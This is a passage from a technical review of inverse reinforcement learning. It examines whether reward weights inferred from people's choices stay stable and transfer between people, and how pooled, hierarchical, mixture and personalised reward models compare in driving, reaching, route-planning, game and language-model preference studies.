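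A joint model can also mislead, because its estimate of a person's weights for each spring uses data from the other. If the investigator correlates these estimates outside the model, part of the agreement comes from the shared data. The investigator has to estimate the correlation within the model and report its uncertainty, which can be very wide for short records.

As with the PRISM ratings, simulations help in interpreting the reliability. An investigator can simulate riders whose weights never change, with records as long as the real ones, and calculate the reliability. If the real riders' reliability is about the same, the data show no sign of change. If it is much lower, either the riders' weights changed or something else changed that the model leaves out.

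### Weights that drift

The reliability formula assumes that people fluctuate around a fixed long-run weight. Under that assumption, a retest after five years should agree with the first test as well as a retest after one. If people drift instead, agreement should decline as the interval grows. The simplest model of drift is a random walk, in which the weight in each period equals the previous weight plus a small random step:

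w_t = w_{t−1} + η_t, where η_t has variance q

If riders' ratios start with a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes and drift each month by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1 minutes, their true ratios will correlate with the starting values at 0.82 after one year and 0.54 after five. Researchers need several retests at different intervals to distinguish drift from fluctuation, because either could produce the same correlation at a single retest.

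To infer drifting weights, an investigator chooses the whole series at once by maximising

Σ ln P(choices in period t | w_t) − Σ (w_t − w_{t−1})² / 2q

The first sum favours weights that explain the choices in each period, and the second penalises sudden jumps. A very small q forces the weights to stay constant, while a very large q amounts to fitting each period separately, so that ordinary scatter looks like a change of taste. One way to choose q is to test different values on choices left out of the fitting. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood et al., 2022) presents an approach of this general kind, which lets an animal's rewards vary over time, and applies it to mice.

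Weights can also vary in a regular way within seconds, as some researchers have inferred for reaching. *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives* reports a similar pattern in people jumping to a target. They prioritized controlling their centre of mass at take-off, their distance from the target in flight, and their centre of mass again on landing. If this pattern recurs in every jump, a person's weights could still be perfectly stable from one day to the next. But a retest has to compare the same phases of the jump, because averages over different mixtures of phases could make an unchanged person look different.

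If a model lets the weights drift, any other gradual change that it leaves out will also appear as drift in the weights. For example, a newcomer may overestimate how long the river road takes, and choose it more often as they learn the true time. If the weights are modeled as a random walk, this change would look like a growing dislike of hills. To separate the two explanations, the investigator could ask the rider at each session how long they think each road takes, and compute the weights from those answers.

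## Whether weights learned from one person predict another

A rider's trade-off ratio can stay the same for years and still predict other people's choices poorly. To test how well it predicts them, an investigator fits weights to several people's records and checks the predictions against held-out behaviour. Investigators usually compare a pooled model with an individual model fitted only to the person's own data. A more direct test is to also predict each person's behaviour from someone else's weights.

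### Own, pooled and borrowed weights

Take the riders from the reliability calculations, with a variance of τ² = 0.25 between riders, ω² = 0.09 between seasons and σ²/n = 6.25/n for the error in an estimate from n mornings. The expected squared error in predicting a rider's true ratio depends on where the estimate comes from:

- the rider's own record, used in the same spring: σ²/n
- the rider's own record, used the next spring: 2ω² + σ²/n
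- the average of a very large group: τ² + ω²
- one other rider's record: 2τ² + 2ω² + σ²/n

| Source of the ratio | 10 mornings, same spring | 100 mornings, same spring | 100 mornings, next spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own record | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Group average | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| One other rider's record | 1.31 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With ten mornings of data, the group average predicts a rider better than the rider's own record does, even though the riders differ. The rider's own record becomes the better predictor only after about 18 mornings for a test in the same spring, and after about 39 for a test a year later. A pooled model may therefore outperform individual models only because the individual records are short.

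Another rider's record is the worst source in every column, because it adds that rider's peculiarities to the estimation error. Even if one person's weights fail for another, a pooled model may still work reasonably well. With 100 mornings, the advantage of a rider's own record over the group average is 0.28 when tested in the same spring but only 0.10 a year later. The same-spring advantage is larger because an unusual season affects both the fitting and the test.

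Some people are also easier to predict than others, whatever weights the investigator uses. A fair comparison therefore takes one person at a time and predicts their unseen behaviour from their own weights, from a pooled model fitted without their data, and from other individuals' weights.

### A hundred highway drivers

Huang and colleagues compared individual and pooled weights for 100 drivers on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. Half of the drivers changed lanes. The reward had seven fitted weights, on speed, forward acceleration and its rate of change, sideways acceleration, closeness to the vehicles in front and behind, and the braking that a manoeuvre forces on other drivers. They fixed an eighth weight, on collisions, at a large negative value.

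The researchers divided each driver's record into 50 five-second segments, fitted the weights to 35 of them and tested them on the other 15. For each test segment, they generated about 30 candidate trajectories and picked the three most probable. The error was the distance between the driver's actual final position and the nearest of the three. This measure depends only on how the weights rank the candidates, so a model can't score better merely by capturing how consistently someone drives.

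| Weights | Mean error, other vehicles replayed from the recording | Mean error, other vehicles forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.07 m | 2.32 m |
| Pooled | 2.68 m | 2.72 m |

With replayed traffic, individual weights reduced the error by a statistically significant 0.62 metres, or 23 per cent. This reduction is small compared with the roughly 2.5 metres between the final positions of candidates with neighbouring target speeds. Both kinds of weights had much lower errors than a standard traffic model (4.50 metres) and the assumption of constant velocity (4.99 metres), but the reward models had three attempts, while those two methods produced only one trajectory each.

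The replayed traffic gave the model information that no driver or self-driving car has, because other vehicles followed their recorded paths unless the candidate manoeuvre got in their way. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recording with forecasts at the planning stage, the error rose by 0.25 metres for individual weights and by 0.04 for pooled ones, and the advantage of individual weights shrank by a third. They attribute the loss mainly to poor estimates of the distances to other vehicles, because most drivers' weights on those distances are high. When they also used forecast traffic for the fitting, the errors were 2.35 metres with individual weights and 3.16 with pooled ones. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on how the investigator models the surrounding traffic.

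The way the researchers split the data is a more serious problem. Fifty five-second segments add up to 250 seconds, but each vehicle took only 50 to 70 seconds to cross the area, so the segments must overlap. If they are evenly spaced over a one-minute record, a new one starts about every 1.1 seconds and shares 3.9 of its five seconds with the next. With a random split, about 92 per cent of test segments have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, so the individual model is tested largely on driving it was already fitted to.

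The pooled model had no such advantage for most drivers, because it was fitted to only 150 segments from 20 vehicles. Those 20 drivers also may not have been typical of the 100 in the test. A pooled model fitted to the training segments of all the other drivers would have been a stronger baseline.

The individual result still has some meaning despite the overlap, because seven weights can't memorise 35 trajectories. But the weights can adapt to the circumstances of one minute. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may seem to care little about speed, and the same lorry is there in the test segments. Fitting the weights to the first 40 seconds and testing them on the last 15 would remove the overlap, and recording the same drivers on another day would remove most of the shared circumstances. Huang and colleagues also didn't apply one driver's weights to another. Their results are consistent with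 real differences in driving style, but can't show how much of the advantage comes from those differences rather than from the circumstances of the recording.

### Reaches by two people and by fifteen

Mehrdad and colleagues did apply one person's weights to another in their 2025 reaching study, but with only two people. Using the minimal-observation method, they fitted weights to ten of the first person's reaches from each of five starting postures. They then predicted that person's other ten reaches from the same posture and 20 reaches by the second person. The table shows the average error in the predicted shoulder and elbow angles.

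| Stretches per reach, each with its own weights | First person, unseen reaches | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9° | 11.5° |
| 6 | 7.7° | 7.9° |
| 8 | 7.0° | 8.2° |

On average, the weights learned from the first person predicted the second person's reaches almost as well as the first person's. Going from six stretches to eight improved predictions of the first person's unseen reaches but slightly worsened predictions for the second person, which would happen if the additional weights captured something specific to the first. The results varied a good deal between postures, though. With eight stretches, the error for the first posture was 4.2 degrees for the first person and 8.5 for the second, while for the second posture it was 6.9 degrees for both.

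Mehrdad and colleagues didn't fit weights to the second person, so nobody knows whether that person's own weights would have given an error of eight degrees or four. They also advise caution because they tested the transfer on only one person.

The 2026 reaching study, with 15 people, compared three levels of pooling. At the most specific level, each person had separate weights for each posture, fitted to three reaches. At the next level, each person had one set of weights for all postures, fitted to five reaches. At the broadest level, everyone shared one set, fitted to 75 reaches, five from each person. All three kinds of weights varied during the movement, unlike the baseline from an earlier study, which gave each person constant weights.

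| Weights | Posture 1 | Posture 2 | Posture 3 | Posture 4 | Posture 5 | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, separate for each posture | 8.51° | 7.47° | 12.11° | 9.43° | 11.17° | 9.74° |
| Personal, same for all postures | 9.10° | 11.17° | 17.44° | 11.26° | 13.57° | 12.51° |
| Shared by everyone, same for all postures | 7.83° | 11.17° | 18.04° | 10.86° | 14.77° | 12.53° |
| Baseline, constant within the movement | 16.16° | 11.95° | 20.21° | 14.56° | 15.45° | 15.67° |

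The means in the last column are recalculated. The study gives an overall error of 11.17 degrees for both the second and third rows, which appears to be a copying error. That figure is the error for posture 5 in the first row, and the separate shoulder and elbow figures, 11.99 and 10.36, match that posture too. The study's reported 27 per cent improvement comes from comparing 11.17 with the baseline's 15.44. With a mean of 12.53 degrees, the shared weights improve on the published baseline by about 19 per cent, or by 20 per cent if the baseline is averaged in the same way.

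The recalculation does not change the most interesting result, that replacing each person's weights with a shared set increased the average error by only 0.02 degrees. The researchers take the shared weights' accuracy as support for a unified principle behind human reaching. But the personal weights were fitted to five reaches and the shared ones to 75. If people differ somewhat and five reaches give noisy estimates, the error from ignoring individual differences can be about as large as the error from noise, just as a rider's own record and the group average predict equally well at about 18 mornings. Fitting the personal weights to 10, 20 and 50 reaches would show whether they eventually become more accurate than the shared ones.

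Giving each person separate weights for each posture reduced the error by almost three degrees. Posture may therefore matter more than identity, though these fits also used three reaches from each posture instead of one. Fitting a fourth set of weights, shared between people but separate for each posture, would help show how much of the improvement depends on the person.

### Google Maps and the average traveller

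The Google Maps model pools travellers on a much larger scale, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) used trips recorded over two weeks, training the model on the earlier dates and testing it on the later ones. They fitted a separate reward for each region of the world, so each reward pools all the travellers in its region.

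The main measure was how often the model's best route exactly matched the route a person took. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8 per cent, using travel times with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, to 49.6 per cent. This is a relative gain of 16 per cent, the lower end of the reported range. The upper end, 24 per cent, is for scooters and other two-wheelers in a smaller set of test cities. A comparison of several reward models for driving in nine cities shows where the improvement came from.

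| Reward | Parameters in a worldwide model | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Linear weights on road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| A separate adjustment for each road segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network and segment adjustments | 360 million | 50.3% |

Almost all of the 360 million parameters belong to individual road segments, and none belong to individual people. Adding the segment parameters to the neural network provided more than half of the total gain. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) gives the example of a road in Nottingham that the map marked as private because it had a large gate. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road, so the fitted model gave that segment a large positive reward. This reward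 corrected an error in the map rather than reflecting a preference for gates, and it has no use on any other road.

The gain shows that travellers' choices have enough in common for a pooled reward to predict new trips better than the earlier rules did. Barnes and colleagues used trips with the travellers' identities removed and did not group them by person, so the gain doesn't show how well the model would predict any particular traveller, or whether that person's own weights would do better. They suggest personalisation for later work.

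About half of the drivers' routes still differed from the model's choice. Some of that gap may come from personal taste, but exact matching is a strict test, since an average drive covers about 100 road segments and a single different segment counts as a failure. If half of the trips between two places follow the river and half go over the hill, even a perfect pooled model that recommends one route can match only half of them. This is true whether each person always takes the same road or everyone alternates, and telling these cases apart requires several trips by the same person.

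The trips also came from people who were using the app's navigation at the time. Some presumably took a route because the app suggested it, so their behaviour reflects the app's earlier recommendations as well as their own preferences.

There is some evidence of differences between groups. When Barnes and colleagues used rewards fitted in one region to predict routes in another, accuracy fell, which they interpret as a sign of local preferences. Differences in the roads could also contribute, because the same recorded feature can affect driving differently from place to place. Even for drivers with identical tastes, an unpaved road may be a minor inconvenience in a dry region and impassable in a wet one.

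### One reward for each cultural group

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, fitted rewards to groups of people instead of individuals. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. Each player had 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as possible. A second cook, controlled by a computer, had to walk much further for onions and repeatedly called for help. The player could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this took time away from making their own soups.

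In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White players 0.14, a statistically significant difference. The standard deviations within the groups were 0.28 and 0.21, both more than twice the gap between the averages. The reported test statistic implies that group membership accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between players, so predicting each player's sharing from their group's average would reduce the squared error by only about 4 per cent compared with using the same average for everybody.

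Some of the variation within the groups must be due to chance, because each player contributed only about ten onion deliveries. The groups also differed in ways other than ethnicity. Women made up 78 per cent of the White players and 52 per cent of the Latino players, and Oliveira and colleagues note that gender and political leaning may also affect sharing.

The researchers used maximum entropy IRL with a neural reward to fit one reward function to each group's deliveries. In the table of rewards they later used for a new task, having an onion in one's own pot was worth 1. The other player having an onion was worth 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. These values differ more than threefold, although the groups' sharing differed by less than a factor of two.

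The researchers then tested in two ways whether the rewards transferred. In six new kitchen layouts, some of which made sharing easier and others harder, the reward fitted to Latino players always gave sharing more weight relative to cooking. In a new game about giving money to a poorer player, a simulated agent with that reward also donated more often. For this second test, the researchers had to specify by hand that having onions in the cooking game corresponded to having money in the new one.

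Only simulated agents played the donation game, so its results show that the rewards carry over to new simulated agents but not whether they predict what people would do. The study also never used the fitted group rewards to predict what an individual player would do. A suitable test would leave one player out when fitting the rewards, then compare how well their own group's reward, the other group's reward, and a shared reward fitted to all the remaining players predict that player's deliveries. Because players vary so much within each group, the group-specific reward would probably predict only slightly better than the shared one.

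Players' sharing also changed within minutes. In the second round, the players took the kitchen with the distant onions, and the computer helped half of them. Those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others' sharing hardly changed. Fitting a reward only to the first round assumes that each group's willingness to share is fixed, but that willingness partly depends on what has just happened to the players.

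### Constrained movements and discretionary choices

Individual weights helped predict driving but not, on average, reaching, at least when each person was given one set for all postures. This may be because people have less to choose in a reach. In the method that Mehrdad and colleagues used, every predicted reach starts at rest in the recorded posture and ends at rest at the bar, whatever the weights are. The experimenters had also placed the bar at 95 per cent of each person's arm length. The calculation uses each person's own upper arm and forearm lengths, so even with shared weights it can predict different movements for people with different bodies.

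The calculation also takes the duration of each reach as given, which removes the large differences in vigour that Berret and colleagues found between people. Personal weights might matter more in a study that predicted both the duration and the path of each reach.

Driving also has some requirements that all drivers share. Huang and colleagues found that most drivers put a high weight on keeping away from the vehicles in front and behind, while their weights on speed, comfort and consideration for others varied more. In the cooking game, players were almost entirely free to choose whether to share. Oliveira and colleagues paid participants a fixed amount, so generous players lost points but no money, and people varied widely in how much they shared.

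This explanation fits the results, but the studies also differ in their data, their error measures and how they separated training from testing. A better test would give the same people both constrained and discretionary tasks. For example, participants could reach at a pace set by a metronome and then at their own pace. If the explanation is right, swapping weights between people should worsen predictions more in the second task.

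Constrained tasks can also make people with different weights look alike. Suppose the cyclist's weights are −0.5 per minute and −0.8 per climb, and a neighbour's are −0.5 per minute and −1.6 per climb. The table shows how often each would choose a road with one extra climb.

| Time saved by the hilly road | Cyclist | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 2 minutes | 55% | 35% |

If the investigator observes only the first kind of journey, the cyclist's weights predict the neighbour's choices almost perfectly, and a pooled model predicts both people's choices well. Their tastes lead to different choices only when the time saved is small enough for the climb to matter.

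The same problem affects the reaching results. The 2026 study argues that an earlier finding about the importance of energy may be unreliable, because many combinations of costs can fit equally well when prediction errors are large. Its own errors were smaller but still averaged more than 12 degrees for the shared weights. The same set of weights could therefore predict two people about equally well even if their own weights on acceleration and torque were quite different. Testing whether the weights themselves are similar would require comparing people's trade-off ratios, with their uncertainties, in movements where different ratios lead to visibly different paths.

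## How weights from many people are used to model a new one

When an investigator has only a few of a newcomer's trips, hierarchical Bayesian estimation can combine individual and pooled information about the newcomer's weights. It treats each person's weights as one draw from a population distribution, learns that distribution from many people's records, and uses it as the prior for the newcomer. The newcomer's choices then move the estimate away from the population average, and more informative choices move it further.

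### Five trips and forty-five

Suppose the trade-off ratios of a town's riders follow a bell curve with a mean μ of 1.6 minutes per climb and a variance τ² of 0.25. A newcomer makes five trips. Weights fitted to those trips alone give a ratio of 3.2, with an estimation variance s² of 0.75. If the estimation errors also follow a bell curve, the newcomer's posterior has the mean

combined estimate = μ + k × (own estimate − μ), where k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

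Here k is 0.25, so the combined estimate is 1.6 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 2.0. After 45 trips, the estimation variance falls to a ninth of what it was, which raises k to 0.75. If the newcomer's own estimate is still 3.2, the combined estimate rises to 2.8. Statisticians call this pull towards the average "shrinkage".

| Trips | Estimation variance | Share given to own data (k) | Combined estimate | Expected squared error |
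|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 45 | 0.083 | 0.75 | 2.8 | 0.06 |

The last column averages over all possible newcomers from the town. With five trips, the combined estimate has an expected squared error of 0.19, compared with 0.75 for the estimate from the newcomer's trips alone and 0.25 for the population mean. If the population distribution is right, the combined estimate has a lower expected squared error than either, however many trips are recorded.

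Shrinkage makes estimates less accurate for unusual people. For a newcomer whose true ratio is 3.2, the expected squared error after five trips is 1.49 with shrinkage and 0.75 without it. The method still performs well on average because such riders are rare, but it would perform badly if the population records came from commuters and the newcomers were racing cyclists.

If riders' ratios never change between sessions, k equals the reliability of the newcomer's own estimate, so the less reliable that estimate is, the closer the model stays to the population mean. In the study of ratings of AI responses, weights estimated from three conversations had a reliability of at most about 0.04 in simulations. A hierarchical model would therefore move at most about 4 per cent of the way from the average towards the person's own estimate.

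Because of seasonal changes, the right amount of shrinkage depends on the date being predicted. With the seasonal variance of 0.09 from the reliability calculations, the best estimate of the newcomer's ratio after 45 trips is 2.9 for this spring but 2.5 for next spring, because part of what made this spring's estimate high will not last.

### Learning the population distribution

The investigator has only imperfect estimates of the riders' true ratios. If 200 riders each make five trips, their estimates will have a variance of about 1.0, of which 0.75 is estimation error. Subtracting the error leaves 0.25 as the variance of the true ratios, τ². Without this step, the investigator would set τ² to 1.0, give the newcomer's own data a share of 0.57 and arrive at a ratio of 2.5 instead of 2.0.

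A fully Bayesian method estimates each person's rewards together with how rewards vary across the population. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) presents such a method for people who do the same task with different preferences, or one person who does several tasks. Its basic algorithm draws many candidate population distributions. From each candidate, it draws a reward function and a rationality parameter for every demonstrator, and it gives more weight to candidates whose draws explain the demonstrations well. The rewards of all the states must add up to 1, so that larger rewards aren't confused with more consistent choices.

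Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the approach only on simulated demonstrators. With one 50-step record from each demonstrator, the hierarchical model recovered better policies than a model that assumed a common reward. Adding more demonstrators improved the hierarchical model but slowly made the common-reward model worse, because it had to fit a growing number of conflicting aims with one function.

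With a population distribution, evidence about one of a person's weights can also change the estimate of another. Suppose each rider also has a trade-off ratio for busy junctions, with the same variance as the ratio for climbs and a correlation of 0.6 between the two. The newcomer's five trips involve hills but no busy junctions. They raise the estimated climb ratio by 0.4 minutes. They also raise the estimated junction ratio by 0.24 minutes, but only because the two ratios are correlated among other riders.

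### Sorting people into types

A bell curve fits some populations badly. In the divided town of one-minute and seven-minute riders, the curve would be centered on the average of four minutes, which doesn't describe any of the riders. A mixture model instead assumes that the population consists of several types, each with its own weights.

In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) used a procedure called expectation–maximisation to sort unlabelled demonstrations by the aims behind them. As Arora and Doshi explain, the investigator has to specify the number of groups before running the procedure.

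1. Guess the weights of each type and its share of the population.
2. For each demonstration, calculate the probability that each type produced it.
3. Refit each type's weights, counting every demonstration in proportion to its probability of belonging to that type, and update the shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Step 2 is the calculation that gave the newcomer to the divided town an 89 per cent probability of being a seven-minute rider after one morning on the river road. In step 3, that morning would count 0.89 towards the seven-minute type's weights and 0.11 towards the other type's. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues demonstrated the method by learning a human driver's preferences in a simple highway simulator.

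*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) does not fix the number of types in advance. It uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that always gives some probability to a new type. Suppose the model has sorted 20 demonstrations into two types, with 12 in one and 8 in the other. If the parameter that controls how readily new types form is 1, the next demonstration has a prior probability of 12/21 of belonging to the first type, 8/21 of belonging to the second, and 1/21 of starting a new one. The model then adjusts these probabilities according to how well each type's reward explains the demonstration.

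Types work better than a continuous spread when there are real gaps between groups. Suppose a newcomer to the divided town has an estimated ratio of five minutes, with an estimation variance of 4. A bell curve with the town's mean and variance gives a combined estimate of 4.7 minutes, a ratio that no rider has. The mixture model gives an 82 per cent probability that the newcomer is a seven-minute rider. If the river road takes five minutes longer but avoids one climb, the mixture model predicts that the newcomer will take it 72 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent under the bell curve.

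The same two-type model would fail in a town where ratios vary smoothly. It would treat a rider with a ratio of 4.5 minutes as a poor example of the seven-minute type, and further trips would only raise the probability it assigns to that wrong type. Adding types helps because enough of them can approximate any smooth curve, so a good fit with three types does not show that there are three kinds of people. An investigator can compare discrete types with smooth variation by testing how well each predicts people left out of the fitting.

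### Types and neighbours at a roundabout

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, made this kind of comparison using 270 recorded trajectories from two roundabouts, one in Germany and one in the United States. They chose drivers who interacted little with other traffic, and fitted costs on acceleration, its rate of change, and departures from a desired speed. They used 210 trajectories for fitting and 60 for testing.

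The mixture model sorted the trajectories into three groups and fitted a cost function to each. A more flexible method fitted a separate cost function to every training trajectory. For a new trajectory, it found the 19 training trajectories with the most similar features and averaged their cost-function weights, with closer neighbours counting for more. The average distance between predicted and actual positions was 9.91 metres with one cost function for everybody, 8.67 metres with three groups and 6.46 metres with the neighbour average.

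Differences within the three groups therefore seem to matter. Changing the number of neighbours also shows the effect of shrinkage. A single nearest neighbour predicted best in simulated data, but in the real data predictions improved as Sun and colleagues averaged more neighbours, which they attribute to noisy measurements and sparse data. The error of 6.46 metres may be slightly too low, because they report the result for the number of neighbours that worked best.

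The flexible methods also had the advantage of using the recent part of each test trajectory to choose its cost function, while the single cost function stayed the same whatever the driver had just done. Grouping by features could also mix the effects of the driver and the surroundings, because two drivers with identical weights may produce different speeds and accelerations on differently shaped roundabouts.

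More fundamentally, the study describes a distribution over trajectories, which need not be a distribution over people. Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, also collected 270 trajectories, but all from one driver, who repeated nine simulated car-following scenarios 30 times each. They fitted separate weights to each three-second segment and used these to build a distribution of cost functions for that driver. Some of the spread must be estimation error, since three seconds of driving provide little information, and some may reflect changes in traffic.

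Pooling one trajectory from each of many drivers mixes the variation within each driver with lasting differences between drivers. Separating the two requires several trajectories from each driver and a model with two levels, one for the spread within each driver and one for the spread between drivers.

### Shared reward features for language models

Developers of language models face the newcomer problem on a large scale. They commonly train a reward model, a program that scores responses, from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. A pooled reward model gives every user the same score. Personal reward models often use a formula that is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning:

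P(user u prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_u · (f(x, y) − f(x, y′))))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two responses, f is a list of reward features that a neural network computes for all users, and w_u holds the user's own weights. The formula describes Boltzmann choice between two options, but the data are comparisons between finished responses, and the user has no sequence of actions to plan. Learning personal reward models is therefore only a related problem, and success at it would not show that weights inferred from driving or cycling transfer in the same way.

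In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learned the features and the training users' weights together. For a new user, they froze the features and fitted only the weights, which is logistic regression and so cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best one. They motivate the approach with a question on which 51 per cent of users prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer the other, so a system that cannot tell users apart will disappoint nearly half of them, however much data it has.

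They also derived a bound on prediction error for new users. Adding raters can reduce this bound to zero, but collecting more examples from a fixed number of raters cannot. The same is true of the error in estimating the town's mean ratio. An estimate from a thousand trips has a variance of 0.004 if each trip is by a different rider, but 0.016 if the trips are by only 20 riders, because those 20 may be unusual. Measuring how much riders differ, however, in practice requires several trips from at least some of them.

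Barreto and colleagues ran their main experiments on simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Given ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model predicted about 70 per cent of their other choices. Retraining only the last layer of a pooled model for each user was no better than using the pooled model unchanged, apparently because it had never learned the features on which users disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, performed no better than chance when given the ten comparisons in their prompts.

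A further test used existing reward models as simulated users. The personalised model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. But each simulated user reflects the averaged judgements of many people, and Barreto and colleagues removed the examples on which the simulated users mostly agreed. Neither experiment measured how well the method predicts an individual person's preferences.

### Results for real and simulated newcomers

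Two methods from 2026 address the shortage of data from each user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) represent a user by a distribution instead of a single set of weights. Their method, variational reward factorisation, works in three steps.

1. A neural network turns each of the user's comparisons into a bell curve over possible preferences, wide if the comparison reveals little.
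2. The method multiplies these curves together, so precise evidence counts for more and the result narrows as evidence accumulates.
3. It measures the distance from the result to each of several shared preference styles, which are also bell curves, and gives closer styles higher weights. The weights add up to 1.

The method models each user as a blend of types. It reduces the influence of comparisons where the user's likely types disagree about how large the reward difference is.

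Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) propose meta reward modelling, which learns good starting weights, in *One Adapts to Any*. For each training user, the method adjusts the starting weights with a small step based on some of the user's comparisons, then tests the adjusted weights on the rest. It updates the shared starting weights and the reward features to improve the results, with extra emphasis on users whom it predicts badly. For a new user, it takes a similar small step from the same starting weights. These act much like a population mean, and the small step keeps the new user's weights fairly close to them.

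The table compares each method with a pooled model, using data from people who were left out of training but supplied some comparisons for adaptation. TL;DR contains judgements of Reddit post summaries, and PRISM is the dataset of rated conversations with language models.

| New users | Method | Pooled model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse (PersonalLLM) | Variational reward factorisation | 90.5% | 95.1% |
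| Real, TL;DR | Variational reward factorisation | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Real, PRISM | Variational reward factorisation | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Real, TL;DR | Meta reward modelling | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Real, PRISM | Meta reward modelling | 64.2% | 64.9% |

The two methods started from different language models and divided the data differently, so results can be fairly compared only within a row. On TL;DR, the first method used 150 training comparisons per user and the second used 100. Meta reward modelling reached 69.6 per cent on TL;DR and 65.2 per cent on PRISM with a newer underlying reward model, but the pooled model in the table did not use that newer model.

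Personalisation added 4.6 percentage points for simulated users and between 0.7 and 2.0 for real ones. Simulated users apply fixed weights consistently, and their designers decide how much the users differ from one another. Real users contradict themselves, may change their priorities between conversations, and in PRISM supply only about six conversations each. Because individual weights are so unreliable in that dataset, shrinkage should yield only a small gain.

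Other methods did worse. Cai and colleagues tested six rival personalised methods on new PRISM users, and only one had a higher average accuracy than the pooled model, by 0.3 points. When they fitted each user's weights separately, without the learned starting point, accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent, below the pooled model's 64.2. Results for people in the training data can hide this problem. In the simulated test by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, the rival method PReF predicted 94.4 per cent of choices by users in the training data but only 81.1 per cent of those by new users, below the pooled model's 90.5.

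A personal model can also be useful because it gives more accurate probabilities. On PRISM, variational reward factorisation reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7, for familiar and new users together. A system could use these probabilities to decide when to ask a user instead of guessing, even if its best guess rarely differs from the pooled model's.

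Cai and colleagues also report that their method was 37.9 per cent accurate, worse than a coin toss, for the tenth of new PRISM users it predicted worst. Chance alone could produce a figure this low. If the method had a true accuracy of 65 per cent for everybody and each person supplied ten test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37 per cent, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that these users have unusual tastes. Testing the same users again would show whether the method really predicts their choices poorly.

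### What response times add

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied models that adapt to a user without refitting (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*). Each model takes the user's past comparisons as part of its input and predicts the next choice. They proved that one simple design can fail for some new users even with unlimited comparisons.

The design is a single-layer transformer with linear attention. It multiplies each past comparison's feature differences by +1 or −1, depending on which option the user chose, and averages the results. It then converts this average into weights using a fixed matrix learned from other users. However, the average does not grow in proportion to the weights. If two options differ by one unit of a single feature with weight w, the average choice is tanh(w/2), which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4.

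Suppose a user has a weight of 1 on brevity and 4 on accuracy, and the model has been given comparisons that vary one feature at a time. A conversion that recovers the brevity weight correctly will put the accuracy weight at about 2.1. The user then compares an answer that is three units briefer with one that is one unit more accurate. Under the true weights, the accurate answer wins by 4 to 3. Under the estimated weights, it loses by about 2.1 to 3, so the model wrongly predicts that the user will prefer the brief answer.

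Sun, Xu and Wei's theorem applies only to a model that must undo a curved relationship with a fixed linear rule. Such a model cannot recover every user's weights from comparisons alone. Logistic regression can, given enough varied comparisons and the right choice formula, so the theorem does not support their broader description of adaptation from comparisons alone as fundamentally impossible.

Response times offer a way around the problem, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence for the two options accumulates at a rate v, equal to the difference in reward, with random fluctuations. The person chooses when the total reaches +½ or −½. If z is the choice, coded as +1 or −1, and t is the time taken, then

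v = average z / (2 × average t)

For a reward difference of 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23, so half their ratio is 1. For a difference of 4, the averages are 0.96 and 0.12, so half their ratio is 4. The ratio grows in proportion to the reward difference, so a linear rule can recover the weights.

Sun, Xu and Wei tested the idea on 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, with each choice leading at random to one of the two foods in the chosen pair. They treated a small group of the participants as new. Given 16 example choices, a version of the language model GPT-2 correctly predicted 63.1 per cent of the new group's choices without response times and 70.5 per cent with them. Response times helped less for the kinds of participants the model had trained on, raising accuracy from 67.5 to 71.0 per cent.

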